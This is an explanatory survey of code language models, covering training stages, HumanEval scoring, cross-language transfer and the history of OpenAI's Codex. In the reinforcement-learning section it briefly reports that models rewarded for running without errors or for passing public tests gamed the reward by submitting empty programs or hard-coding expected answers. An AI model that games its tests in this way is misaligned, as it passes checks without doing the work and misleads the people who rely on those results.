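# Codex and code-specialised language models: from one programming language to many

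## What code models are and how they are trained and scored

A code model is a language model that writes source code, given a description in English or the first lines of a file. The best-known early example is Codex, which OpenAI made in 2021 by training a GPT model further on public Python files. Code-specialised models such as Codex learn mainly from source code, at least in their later training. Much programming work has since moved to general models, which developers train for many kinds of task, including programming. A coding agent is a model that can also edit files, run programs and react to the results over many steps.

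Python is one of several hundred programming languages in public use. A model that is good at Python may also be good at Java or OCaml, and there is more than one possible explanation for this. Telling the explanations apart requires some knowledge of how these models are trained and scored.

### Tokens

A separate program, the tokeniser, splits text into tokens, which are chunks ranging from a single character to a whole word. The language model takes in a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Most tokenisers build their vocabulary by starting from single characters, finding the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample, merging it into a new unit, and repeating. Common strings therefore end up as one token and rare ones as several. *On the Effect of Token Merging on Pre-trained Models for Code* (2025) gives the example of the name `getUserDetails`, which may be split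 into `get`, `User` and `Details`.

A compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run, splits code according to the language's grammar, so `x+1` is always a name, an operator and a number. *TokDrift* (2025) points out that a model's tokens often cut across these units. The model has to learn each language's grammar from examples.

Tokenisers used to be a handicap for code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex, found that GPT-3's tokeniser wasted tokens on indentation. They added tokens for runs of spaces, which reduced the number of tokens needed for the same code by about 30%. The problem has since largely gone away. Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, found that GPT-2's tokeniser fits 29–51% less code into each token than three recent tokenisers, which are nearly identical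 to each other on code. Tokenisers are therefore unlikely to explain why one recent model handles a rare language better than another.

### Three stages of training

The usual recipe, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Parallel-SFT*, has three stages: pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

In pretraining, a model is trained to predict each next token in a huge body of text and code. Each wrong prediction leads to a small adjustment of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Code-specialised models often go through a second round of pretraining. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen Team continued pretraining a general model on trillions of tokens. The data covered 370 programming languages, up from 92 in an earlier series.

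Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, selected set of examples, typically instructions paired with good answers. It turns a model that can continue a file into one that does what a user asks.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term from *Tulu 3* (2024), needs no model answers. The model writes its own programs, a machine runs them against tests, and passing earns a reward. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, give a clear instance. For each problem their model writes 32 programs. The system compiles and runs each one on sample inputs, then assigns a reward R of 1 if the program behaves as the examples require and 0 otherwise. It then compares each reward with those of the rest of the group:

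advantage = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 8 of the 32 programs pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6, so the update makes the passing programs more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all 32 fail, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model must therefore succeed occasionally before it can improve, which is hard in a rare language. In Fortran, however, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues found that a success rate of 0.09% across the training problems was enough to start.

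The checker tests only what a program does, so it works for nearly any language. Adding a language requires a configuration file of a few lines, with the commands to install the language and to compile and run programs in it. When the team rewarded code for running without errors, or for passing only the public tests, models were very likely to exploit the reward, for example by submitting empty programs or hard-coding the expected answers.

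How much each training stage contributes depends on the set-up. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) started from a small Nvidia model that scored 130 of 600 points on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. Fine-tuning on worked solutions raised its score to 280, and reinforcement learning added only 11 points. But a stronger model had written those solutions, so much of the gain came from that model's skill, and the two stages may contribute in different proportions elsewhere.

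### One function, two languages

Here is a small Python function that counts the different words in a list, ignoring capital letters:

```python
def count_distinct(words):
    seen = set()
    for word in words:
        seen.add(word.lower())
    return len(seen)
```

And here is the same thing in Java:

```java
import java.util.HashSet;
import java.util.List;
import java.util.Set;

class Words {
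    static int countDistinct(List<String> words) {
        Set<String> seen = new HashSet<>();
        for (String word : words) {
            seen.add(word.toLowerCase());
        }
        return seen.size();
    }
}
```

Both versions use the same algorithm. They go through the list, put each word in lower case, add it to a collection that ignores duplicates, and report its size. Two such versions of one program are called parallel programs. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) write more generally in *Scaling Laws for Code* that programming languages share core concepts for handling data and controlling logic, however different they look.

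Almost everything else differs. Python marks the body of the loop with indentation, and Java uses braces. Java requires a declared type for the list, for each word and for the result. Python's `set` is always available, while the Java version must import its equivalent from a library. Python's `lower` method is called `toLowerCase` in Java. The tools for running programs also differ. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) studied coding agents in four languages, where the agents had to run Python files directly, compile Java in a separate step, and use the build tools Cargo for Rust and Dune for OCaml.

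A model could produce the right algorithm and still write `word.lower()` in the Java version, which the compiler would reject. A failed test does not by itself show whether the error was in the algorithm or in the use of the language.

### High-resource and low-resource languages

A high-resource language has a lot of public code for models to learn from, while a low-resource language has little. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) counted public repositories on GitHub, the largest host of shared code, in July 2025. They add a class of no-resource languages, which are so new that models have been trained on almost no code written in them.

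| Language | Class | Public GitHub repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Python | high-resource | 21,500,000 |
| Java | high-resource | 18,700,000 |
| R | low-resource | 981,000 |
| Lua | low-resource | 517,000 |
| Haskell | low-resource | 155,000 |
| Julia | low-resource | 81,000 |
| Racket | low-resource | 22,200 |
| Gleam | no-resource | 2,900 |
| MoonBit | no-resource | 400 |

The class boundaries are a convention. R has over forty times as many repositories as Racket and sits in the same class.

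Repository counts are also only a proxy for what is in a model's training data. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues report that 10 of 619 languages make up over 90% of the code in The Stack v2, the largest public collection. The makers of closed models do not publish their training mixtures, so outsiders can only assume they are similar. A language with few repositories also tends to have few curated examples for fine-tuning and few ready-made test systems for reinforcement learning, so a weak score in Julia may not be due to pretraining alone.

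### HumanEval and pass@k

To score Codex, Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each gives the model the first line of a function and a short description, and the model writes the body. An average of 7.7 tests per problem then call the function and check what it returns. Earlier work had often compared a model's code with a reference solution word by word, but correct programs can look very different. Wrong programs from Codex often scored higher than right ones on the usual measure of textual overlap.

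A model that samples its output gives different answers on different tries, so a score has to say how many tries it allows. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. To estimate it for one problem, generate n programs, where n is at least k, count the number c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the probability that k programs drawn from the n are all failures. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

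Suppose 20 samples are drawn and 5 pass. Pass@1 is then 1 − 15/20, or 25%. For pass@5, there are 15,504 ways to choose five samples, and 3,003 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 3,003/15,504, or about 81%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁵ gives 76%, but Chen and colleagues warn that it is biased, and on average its results are too low.

The choice of k changes what the score measures. If one model passes on 5 of 20 samples for every problem, and another always solves a quarter of the problems and never the rest, both have a pass@1 of 25%. At k = 5, the first scores 81% and the second still scores 25%. A large k rewards variety, and using it assumes that somebody has tests to pick out the working program. Pass@1 is the relevant number for a user who wants one answer and has no tests.

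HumanEval's problems were deliberately new in 2021, because GitHub already held solutions to many published puzzles and a model trained on GitHub might have memorised them. That protection no longer holds. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a Baidu model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which answered one HumanEval problem and then wrote out the next ones with their reference solutions, including a typing error in the original. The model reproduced 96% of the test's problems in this way, while a comparable DeepSeek model reproduced 9%. Without credit for these leaked problems, the Baidu model's score fell from 100% to under 4%. The lower score is a minimum, since a model may well be able to solve a problem it has also memorised, but the original 100% is not evidence of skill. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the field, treats even HumanEval+, a version with stricter tests, as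 only a point of comparison with earlier work.

Every HumanEval problem is in Python, so the benchmark can't measure how well a model writes code in other languages unless someone translates the problems.

### Three explanations for skill in a second language

A model known for its Python may also write good Julia simply because its training data contained Julia. If so, a model's skill in a language should rise and fall with the amount of that language in its training data, and it should make basic syntax errors in languages missing from the data. Giagnorio and colleagues saw the second pattern in Gleam and MoonBit, where most failures were syntax errors, around two-thirds of them even for GPT-4o, the best of the four models in those languages. In better-known languages the share was typically below 10%, although it was about 30% in Java. The first pattern was less consistent. The models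 did better in Lua than in R in eleven of twelve comparisons, although Lua has about half as many repositories. The researchers suspect that Lua's greater similarity to Python helped.

Cross-language transfer means that training in one language improves a model's performance in another. This is a causal claim, and a correlation between Python and Julia scores does little to support it, because a larger or better-trained model will tend to be better at both. Testing it requires changing the training in one language while holding the other fixed. Yang and colleagues do this in pretraining by comparing two models. One trains on 64 billion tokens of the target language twice, and the other trains on them once, mixed with 64 billion tokens of a second language. If the second model predicts the target language better, the other language helped more than repetition did. In *Parallel-SFT*, Wu and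 colleagues use reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for programs in one language and then testing it in another. Improvement in the second language favours transfer, and a flat or falling score counts against it. The test languages are Go, PHP and Ruby, which almost certainly appeared in the model's pretraining data, so even a clear gain would show only that new skill transfers to a language the model had already partly learned.

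The third possibility is in-session adaptation, in which an agent works out the language during the task by reading, running and correcting code, without any change to its weights. If this is happening, the score should depend on what the agent is allowed to do in the session. Sharma and Chopra's *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) contains 80 simple problems to be solved in deliberately strange languages, including Befunge-98, whose programs are two-dimensional grids. The best result was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, against 100% on the same problems in Python. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) then let GPT-5.4 work as an agent, with files to edit, unlimited trial runs and three submissions per problem. It solved all 80 in Befunge-98. Training data can hardly explain the difference, since the model was the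 same both times.

Adaptation also affects how much work a model needs to solve a problem, which final scores don't show. In the *Tokenmaxxing* study, Wu and colleagues found that accuracy barely depended on the language for four of their five models, but every model used more tokens in OCaml than in Python, between 1.28 and 1.69 times as many on the same problems. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 typically had a working program after one turn in Python and after six in OCaml.

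The explanations can also be true together, which causes most of the difficulty. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to print code in Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands, instead of writing it directly. When the researchers ruled out such generators, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 of 80 problems, down from 64. It had adapted during the session, but mostly by using a skill in ordinary programming languages that it had learned in training.

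## The Codex record: from a Python model in 2021 to general models in 2026

OpenAI has used the name Codex for a research model, a series of commercial models, a coding agent and an app. It has twice dropped its separate coding models in favour of general ones, in 2023 and in 2026. This history shows what OpenAI chose to build, but it is weaker evidence of why, because one model is easier to maintain and sell than two, regardless of what the models have learned.

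### Assistants before Codex

Microsoft had a coding assistant for several languages before the first Codex paper, which dealt only with Python. In *IntelliCode Compose*, Svyatkovskiy, Deng and colleagues (2020) described a tool that suggests up to a whole line of code as a programmer types. They trained its model, a variant of GPT-2, from scratch on 1.2 billion lines of Python, C#, JavaScript and TypeScript from about 52,000 popular GitHub projects.

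The team also trained single-language models for comparison, which makes this an early test of whether programming languages help or hinder one another in training. At first, a model trained on all four languages without labels did much worse than the single-language models. On a test set drawn from all four languages, its suggestions had an edit similarity of 56.3% to what the programmer had written. (Edit similarity falls with every character that would have to change.) When the researchers put the name of the language at the start of each training example, a model of the same size scored 81.5%. Adding a second training task, identifying the language, raised the score to 82.1%.

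This last model beat the single-language models in JavaScript and TypeScript on every measure. In C# it was about level on two measures and clearly behind on a third. Mixing languages therefore had some benefit, but an uneven one. The evidence is also limited to short completions, as the suggestions programmers accepted averaged 25 characters, and edit similarity measures only textual overlap.

Svyatkovskiy and colleagues wanted one model for two reasons. They expected languages with little code to benefit from transfer from the popular ones, and they expected a single model to be easier to maintain and serve. The second reason would hold even without transfer, and OpenAI gave a similar one when it merged its own models in 2026.

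### The 2021 paper

The research Codex was narrower than a tool Microsoft had described a year earlier, because the code it was trained on was all Python. Chen and colleagues collected this code in May 2020 from 54 million public GitHub repositories, which yielded 179 GB of unique files under 1 MB each. They removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters or digits, which left 159 GB. They then trained GPT models of various sizes, up to 12 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on 100 billion tokens of this code.

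The results on HumanEval were:

| Model | Training | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters | general text | near 0% | near 0% |
| Tabnine, largest free version | a commercial code-completion system | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | mixed text, 8% of it GitHub code | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 300 million parameters | Python files | 13.2% | 36.3% |
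| Codex, 12 billion parameters | Python files | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S, 12 billion parameters | Python files, then selected functions | 37.7% | 77.5% |

GPT-J was a general model with a modest share of code in its training data, and a Codex model with a twentieth of its parameters did slightly better. In 2021, then, specialising on code made a model much more skilled for its size. Size still mattered within the Codex series, where each doubling of the parameter count reduced the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen Python, by about 9%.

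Chen and colleagues expected that starting from GPT-3 would produce better models, because GPT-3 was already good at English and HumanEval's problems come with English descriptions. To their surprise, the models that started from GPT-3 ended up no better than models trained from scratch. They did learn faster, so the team kept GPT-3 as the starting point. Chen and colleagues suggest that the Python dataset may have been so large that earlier training made no difference to the final result. If so, earlier training could still help a lot in a language with a thousandth as much code. The finding also concerns transfer from English text to Python, so it isn't evidence against transfer from Python to Julia.

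The Codex-S results show how much a score depends on the match between training data and test. The test uses short functions with descriptions, but most Python on GitHub takes other forms, including classes, scripts, configuration files and even stored data. The team gathered about 10,000 problems from programming contests and interview sites and about 40,000 functions from open-source projects, dropped those that Codex failed in all 100 tries, and trained Codex further on the rest. This raised pass@1 by an average of 6.5 percentage points across model sizes. The added training was also in Python, so a difference of this size between a model's scores in two languages could equally come from the kind of code the model was trained on in each.

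The best of these models was still weak. Chen and colleagues built artificial problems by chaining simple steps such as "convert the string to lowercase", and each added step cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three. They expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory course to solve more of HumanEval than the 12-billion-parameter Codex did. They did not measure how well it wrote languages other than Python.

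### The model that customers got

GitHub Copilot, the assistant that brought Codex to most of its users, ran on what Chen and colleagues call a distinct production version, descended from the research models. In August 2021 OpenAI opened Codex to outside developers through its API, which lets other companies' programs call a model. OpenAI described the API model as "most capable in Python" but proficient in over a dozen languages, including JavaScript, Go, Perl, PHP, Ruby, Swift and TypeScript.

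The API model could write a dozen languages, and training on those languages is enough to explain this without any transfer of skill from Python. Chen and colleagues put their Python dataset at hundreds of millions of lines, while OpenAI put the API model's training data at billions of lines of public source code. Some of the extra code may have been more Python, but most of it was probably in other languages. OpenAI never published the shares. The model was best at Python, but either explanation would account for that. Models such as CodeGen and StarCoder, whose developers published their training mixtures, are better suited to testing for transfer.

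OpenAI called Codex a general-purpose programming model, applicable to "essentially any programming task (though results may vary)", but did not predict how results would vary by language. In 2020, Svyatkovskiy and colleagues had expressed the hope that training on popular languages would improve results in the others, but this was still unconfirmed.

OpenAI's documentation for researchers listed a Codex model, code-davinci-002, as the base of the early GPT-3.5 models, the series behind the first ChatGPT. In 2023 OpenAI shut down its separate Codex models in favour of general ones, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5*. If GPT-3.5 was built on a code model, the general models that replaced Codex owed much to it.

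### A contest-tuned model against a more general one

Companies seldom publish a test of their specialised model against their own general one. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes close. It covers three systems. The first, o1, is a general model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. The second, o1-ioi, is o1 with further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and a hand-designed procedure for choosing which answers to submit. The third, o3, is o1's successor, with more reinforcement learning and no procedure designed for contests.

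In the hand-designed procedure for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, the researchers split each problem into its scored subtasks and had o1-ioi write 10,000 programs for each subtask. The model also wrote generators for test inputs and checkers to throw out invalid ones. The researchers ran all the programs on 256 of these inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs. They ranked the groups using a learned score and the results on public tests, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit as for human contestants.

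On problems from Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests and rates participants, o1 earned a rating of 1673, better than 89% of competitors. The extra training on programming raised the rating to 1807, and adding the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. An early version of o3 reached 2724, at the 99.8th percentile.

| System | Codeforces rating | Olympiad 2024, 50 submissions per problem |
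|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, with selection procedure | 2214 | 213 of 600 |
| o3 | 2724 | 396 of 600 |

The olympiad's gold threshold was about 360. Fifty random submissions from o1-ioi would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure added nearly 60 points. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, o1-ioi reached 362, which means it often failed to select a good program that was among its candidates. For o3, the researchers drew only about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. During training, o3 had also learned on its own to check its work by writing a slow but simple solution alongside the fast one and comparing their outputs.

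OpenAI concludes that reinforcement learning at scale can replace strategies engineered for one domain. But the test is badly confounded as a comparison of specialised with general training, because OpenAI gave o3 more training computation than o1, and the version that attempted the olympiad problems also had newer data. A fair comparison would have used an o3 tuned for contests, but OpenAI reports no such system. Calling o3 general also doesn't mean that its training neglected code, since OpenAI trained even o1 to write and run programs.

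Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, 134 from training and 407 from the selection procedure. Moving to o3 added another 510, so a developer who waited for the next general model gained about as much again without building anything special for contests. That is a strong commercial argument against specialising when general models are improving quickly, even if specialising helps.

Ficek and colleagues compared the same model before and after narrow training, which OpenAI's paper did not do. Contest training more than doubled their small Nvidia model's score on the 2025 olympiad, to 48.5% of the available points with one sample, while Nvidia's own far larger general model scored 45.5%. Contest training then raised the large model's score by only 5.2 points. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because the large model had a shorter course of fine-tuning and no reinforcement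 learning on code, but it also had less left to learn. The general model GLM-5.2 scored higher than both specialised models with one sample, at 66.0%.

Even after o3, specialised systems can still win when a team adds a hand-designed search procedure. Ficek and colleagues ran a version of the large model on the 2026 olympiad problems before their public release, under the contestants' limits on time and submissions but outside the official contest. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs per problem, the system submits ten that differ from one another, and the scores go back to the model for the next round. The system scored 535 of 600, above the best human score of 498.

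Both teams specialised their models in programming-contest problems. Their reinforcement learning centred on C++, the usual language of such contests, and neither team measured how this training affected the models' performance in Python or Java.

### The return of Codex and the merger into GPT-5.4

Three months after publishing the o3 results, OpenAI brought the Codex name back for a model that it had specialised from o3. The main steps in the whole history are these:

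| Date | Release | Relation to general models |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | research Codex | further training of GPT models on Python |
| August 2021 | Codex in the API | descended from GPT-3, trained on text and code |
| 2023 | shutdown of the first Codex line | general models take over |
| May 2025 | codex-1 | specialised from o3 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | specialised from GPT-5 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | last separate coding model |
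| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | general model that takes over from GPT-5.3-Codex |
| July 2026 | new ChatGPT desktop app | combines ChatGPT with the Codex agent |

OpenAI had changed how it specialised models for code. The 2021 model differed from GPT-3 because it had been trained on a vast amount of Python. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex, like codex-1 before it, by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks in a variety of environments. The training aimed to make the model write code in the style that human reviewers prefer, follow instructions closely, and run tests repeatedly until they pass. These ways of working as an agent apply in Java much as they do in Python. The knowledge of the languages presumably came from the underlying general model.

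GPT-5.4 ended the separate line. OpenAI called it the first of its main reasoning models to incorporate the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, and published scores for both, along with the older general model GPT-5.2:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | fixing issues in real software | 55.6% | 56.8% | 57.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | working at the command line | 62.2% | 77.3% | 75.1% |
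| BrowseComp | finding obscure facts on the web | 65.8% | 77.3% | 82.7% |
| GDPval | professional work in 44 occupations | 70.9% | 70.9% | 83.0% |
| OpenAI's banking test | building financial spreadsheets | 68.4% | 79.3% | 87.3% |
| FinanceAgent v1.1 | financial analysis | 59.5% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | advanced science questions | 92.4% | 92.6% | 92.8% |

The merger made little difference to coding performance. GPT-5.4 scored 0.9 points higher than the coding model on SWE-Bench Pro and 2.2 points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which measures command-line skill. OpenAI went ahead with the merger despite the small loss on that benchmark.

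More surprisingly, the middle column shows that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, matched or beat GPT-5.2 on web research, science questions and general professional work, and fell behind only on FinanceAgent. It was also the newer model, so its coding training may not explain these scores. Either way, by early 2026 OpenAI was maintaining two broadly capable models, one with extra training in programming. Combining them was a much smaller step than replacing the 2021 Codex with GPT-3 would have been.

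The merger doesn't show that training aimed at code had become unnecessary. OpenAI may have moved the same coding tasks into GPT-5.4's training, which is the natural reading of "incorporates". But general training may also have become good enough to make specialised training redundant, or OpenAI may have accepted slightly worse coding for a simpler range of models. It has not published enough about GPT-5.4's training to show which explanation is right.

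OpenAI said it chose the name GPT-5.4 partly "to simplify the choice between models when using Codex", where Codex now means the agent software. When GPT-5.5 came out, Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, confirmed that there was no longer a separate line of coding models, The Decoder reported.

OpenAI was cutting back on products at the time. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, one of its senior executives, told staff in a memo that they had been "spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks", according to The News International's *OpenAI’s desktop ‘superapp’ could transform how users interact with AI*. In June, Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI to roll Codex, ChatGPT and Atlas into desktop superapp within weeks* that OpenAI was repositioning Codex, until then a tool for developers, as a productivity platform for whole companies, because more and more people who don't program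 were using it. The combined desktop app arrived in July. Chris (2026), writing in German in *OpenAI bündelt Codex, ChatGPT Work und Browser in einer App*, noted that OpenAI had apparently built it on the Codex app, so it was existing ChatGPT users who had to adjust. An agent that can read files, run programs and check the results is also useful for spreadsheets and reports, which gives a company a reason to build coding skill into its main model even if no programmer asks for it.

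### Who still makes coding models

OpenAI has continued to use its general models as its coding models since then. When GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reached GitHub Copilot in November 2026, Mint's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol arrive in GitHub Copilot with smarter coding* described Astra as a model for software, scientific research and computer-based tasks, and said it also makes better presentations. OpenAI still makes some specialised models, and announced GPT-6 Cyber, for security work, in the same month.

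In October 2026, the French company Mistral also released the weights of a general model, its trillion-parameter flagship Mistral Large 4, and promoted it as the best open-weight model for coding. The model combines instruction-following, reasoning and agentic abilities, according to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, but Mistral also plans to build specialised models on it for particular tasks and industries.

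Several other developers still release separate coding models. Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder-Next in 2026. Cohere's *North Mini Code* presents a 30-billion-parameter model as the company's first for developers. Cohere justifies the model by saying it performs well on minimal hardware, which matters to customers who want to run a model themselves.

Microsoft is the clearest case, because it has built its own coding models even though it already sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's general models through Copilot. It released MAI-Code-1-Flash in June 2026. On 17 November, GitHub (2026) made two successors available in Copilot. MAI Code 2 is for complex work across many files, and the cheaper MAI Code 2 Flash is for routine edits.

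The main reason Microsoft gives for building specialised models is price. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that building models for particular domains keeps costs low while matching rivals (CNA, *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity as it takes on Anthropic*). Microsoft says MAI Code 2 delivers 98% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 40% of the price. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* cautions that such comparisons use selected benchmarks and that promotional discounts may make the prices look more favourable.

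There is also a technical reason. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) explains that the company trained the model inside the software that runs Copilot, so that the model could practise with the tools it would later use. Microsoft reports a score of 51.2% on SWE-Bench Pro in that setting, against 35.2% for Anthropic's small general model Claude Haiku 4.5. Testing in Copilot's software is a fair way to choose a model for Copilot, but it gives an advantage to a model trained there, so the result doesn't show how much of the 16-point lead comes from better programming and how much from familiarity with the tools.

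Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) describes how the company further trained its coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, on spreadsheet tasks using reinforcement learning. Microsoft says that, judging by user feedback, the resulting model matches GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks. The model is small enough to run on older Nvidia chips as well as recent ones, which lowers the cost of offering it to Excel users.

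The HumanEval scores of 2021 already suggested similar reasons, when a small Codex model matched a general model twenty times its size. None of the companies argues that the best coding model has to be a separate one. The Indian Express points out that a model built for everyday coding will be weaker at advanced mathematics or scientific research. Microsoft is also working on a general frontier model.

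## Pretraining experiments: one programming language or many

Better evidence about transfer comes from developers who published more about their training data than OpenAI did. Several released a model in two versions, one trained on many languages and one given extra training on Python. A few research teams have also trained models from scratch on different combinations of languages.

### The same model before and after extra Python

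In *CodeGen*, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022) at Salesforce trained models in three stages. The first stage used mostly English text with some GitHub code. The second used code in C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python, and produced CodeGen-Multi. The third used only Python, which produced CodeGen-Mono and raised the largest model's pass@1 on HumanEval from 18.3% to 29.3%. The team tested the models only in Python, so the results don't show how the third stage affected performance in Java or Go.

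Two pairs from 2023 do have scores in other languages. StarCoderBase, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, had trained on a trillion tokens when its developers gave it another 35 billion tokens of Python and called the result StarCoder. At Meta, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023), in *Code Llama*, started from the general model Llama 2. They trained it on 500 billion tokens, mostly code, to make Code Llama (a trillion for the largest version). Another 100 billion tokens, three-quarters of them Python, made Code Llama - Python. They also set out scores for both pairs on HumanEval problems translated into C++, Java, PHP, TypeScript, C# and Bash:

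| Model | Extra training | Python, before and after | Average of six other languages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 16 billion parameters | Python | 18.3% → 29.3% | not reported |
| StarCoder, 15.5 billion | 35 billion tokens of Python | 30.4% → 33.6% | 25.0% → 25.3% |
| Code Llama, 7 billion | 100 billion tokens, 75% Python | 33.5% → 38.4% | 26.3% → 27.5% |
| Code Llama, 13 billion | same | 36.0% → 43.3% | 30.6% → 31.5% |
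| Code Llama, 34 billion | same | 48.8% → 53.7% | 36.4% → 35.1% |
| Code Llama, 70 billion | same | 53.0% → 57.3% | 45.3% → 45.0% |

Python scores improved every time, while the average for the other languages moved by at most 1.3 points. That average should have risen if skill in Python carried over freely, and fallen if specialising in Python crowded the other languages out, but the two effects could have cancelled out. Code Llama also had some protection against forgetting, since a tenth of its extra training data was ordinary code in many languages.

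Scores in some languages changed much more than the averages. After extra training on Python, StarCoder's score fell from 17.3% to 1.2% in Ruby and from 11.8% to 0.1% in Racket, but rose by more than five points in Swift and R. The smallest Code Llama lost nine points in TypeScript and gained eight in PHP, while the next larger model gained nearly six in TypeScript. A score based on about 160 problems has a standard error of nearly four points, so much of this variation may be due to chance.

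StarCoder's performance in Ruby fell too far for that to explain it. One possible reason is that Ruby functions begin with `def`, as Python functions do, so a model trained heavily on Python may continue in Python. *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues, 2022) describes this confusion in models that had not been trained on Ruby. The confusion can't explain the drop in Racket, which looks nothing like Python. The model may have lost what little ability it had in Racket.

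In all these pairs, the Python version had more training as well as more Python, so the comparisons can't separate the two effects. To isolate the effect of Python, Meta would have needed a third model trained on another 100 billion tokens of the original mixture, and it reported none. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter Python models also skipped infilling training, in which the model learns to fill a gap in the middle of a file. But Rozière and colleagues found that infilling training lowered scores by only about one point on average, which is too little to account for the gains.

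Code Llama was trained on all of the Python data about twice before the extra stage began. That stage repeated the same files almost four more times, and the scores still rose. Repeating data therefore has some value, which matters for the experiments below that use repetition as a baseline.

Rozière and colleagues at Meta also found that starting from a general model helped considerably, whereas Chen and colleagues had found that starting from GPT-3 made no difference to Codex's final performance. An identical 7-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch on Code Llama's 500 billion tokens, finished with the loss that Code Llama had reached about halfway through training, and the gap was still growing. However, Code Llama started from Llama 2, which had already seen 80 billion tokens of code, so its head start was partly in programming.

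### Models trained from scratch

PolyCoder, from Carnegie Mellon University, is sometimes a better comparison because it was trained only on code. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022) trained it on 39 billion tokens of code in 12 languages, of which only 2.5 billion were Python. They compared it with CodeParrot, an earlier model trained on 26 billion tokens of Python alone. PolyCoder scored 5.6% on HumanEval and CodeParrot 3.6%, although PolyCoder was trained on about a tenth as much Python.

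PolyCoder's higher score is weak evidence for transfer because the model was larger, with 2.7 billion parameters to CodeParrot's 1.5 billion. Among the smaller versions, CodeParrot did better. Its 110-million-parameter model scored 3.8%, while PolyCoder models with 160 million and 400 million parameters scored 2.1% and 3.0%. All the scores are also so low that a handful of problems determines the ranking.

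The team also measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. CodeParrot's perplexity was 2.95 in Python, 6.79 in Java and 19.23 in C. PolyCoder's was 2.92 in Java and 2.33 in C. Training on Python alone left CodeParrot very poor at predicting C, even though both languages have loops, functions and variables.

*AlphaCode* provides a larger gap in favour of many languages. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports on a system that DeepMind built for programming contests, and compares versions of a billion-parameter model that differ in their pretraining data. The figures are the share of problems solved when the system may submit ten programs, chosen from 1,000 or 100,000 samples:

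| Pretraining data | 1,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| GitHub, Python only | 5.8% | 15.5% |
| general text with some GitHub code | 9.7% | 21.2% |
| GitHub, all languages | 12.4% | 21.5% |

The model pretrained on all languages solved twice as many problems as the Python-only model at the smaller sample size. But DeepMind also fine-tuned the Python-only model on Python solutions alone and had it answer only in Python, while the other models could learn from solutions in other languages and answer in those languages. The gap therefore reflects differences in fine-tuning and in the choice of language at test time, as well as in pretraining. The model pretrained on mostly English text also beat the Python-only model, and with enough samples it did about as well as the model pretrained on all of GitHub.

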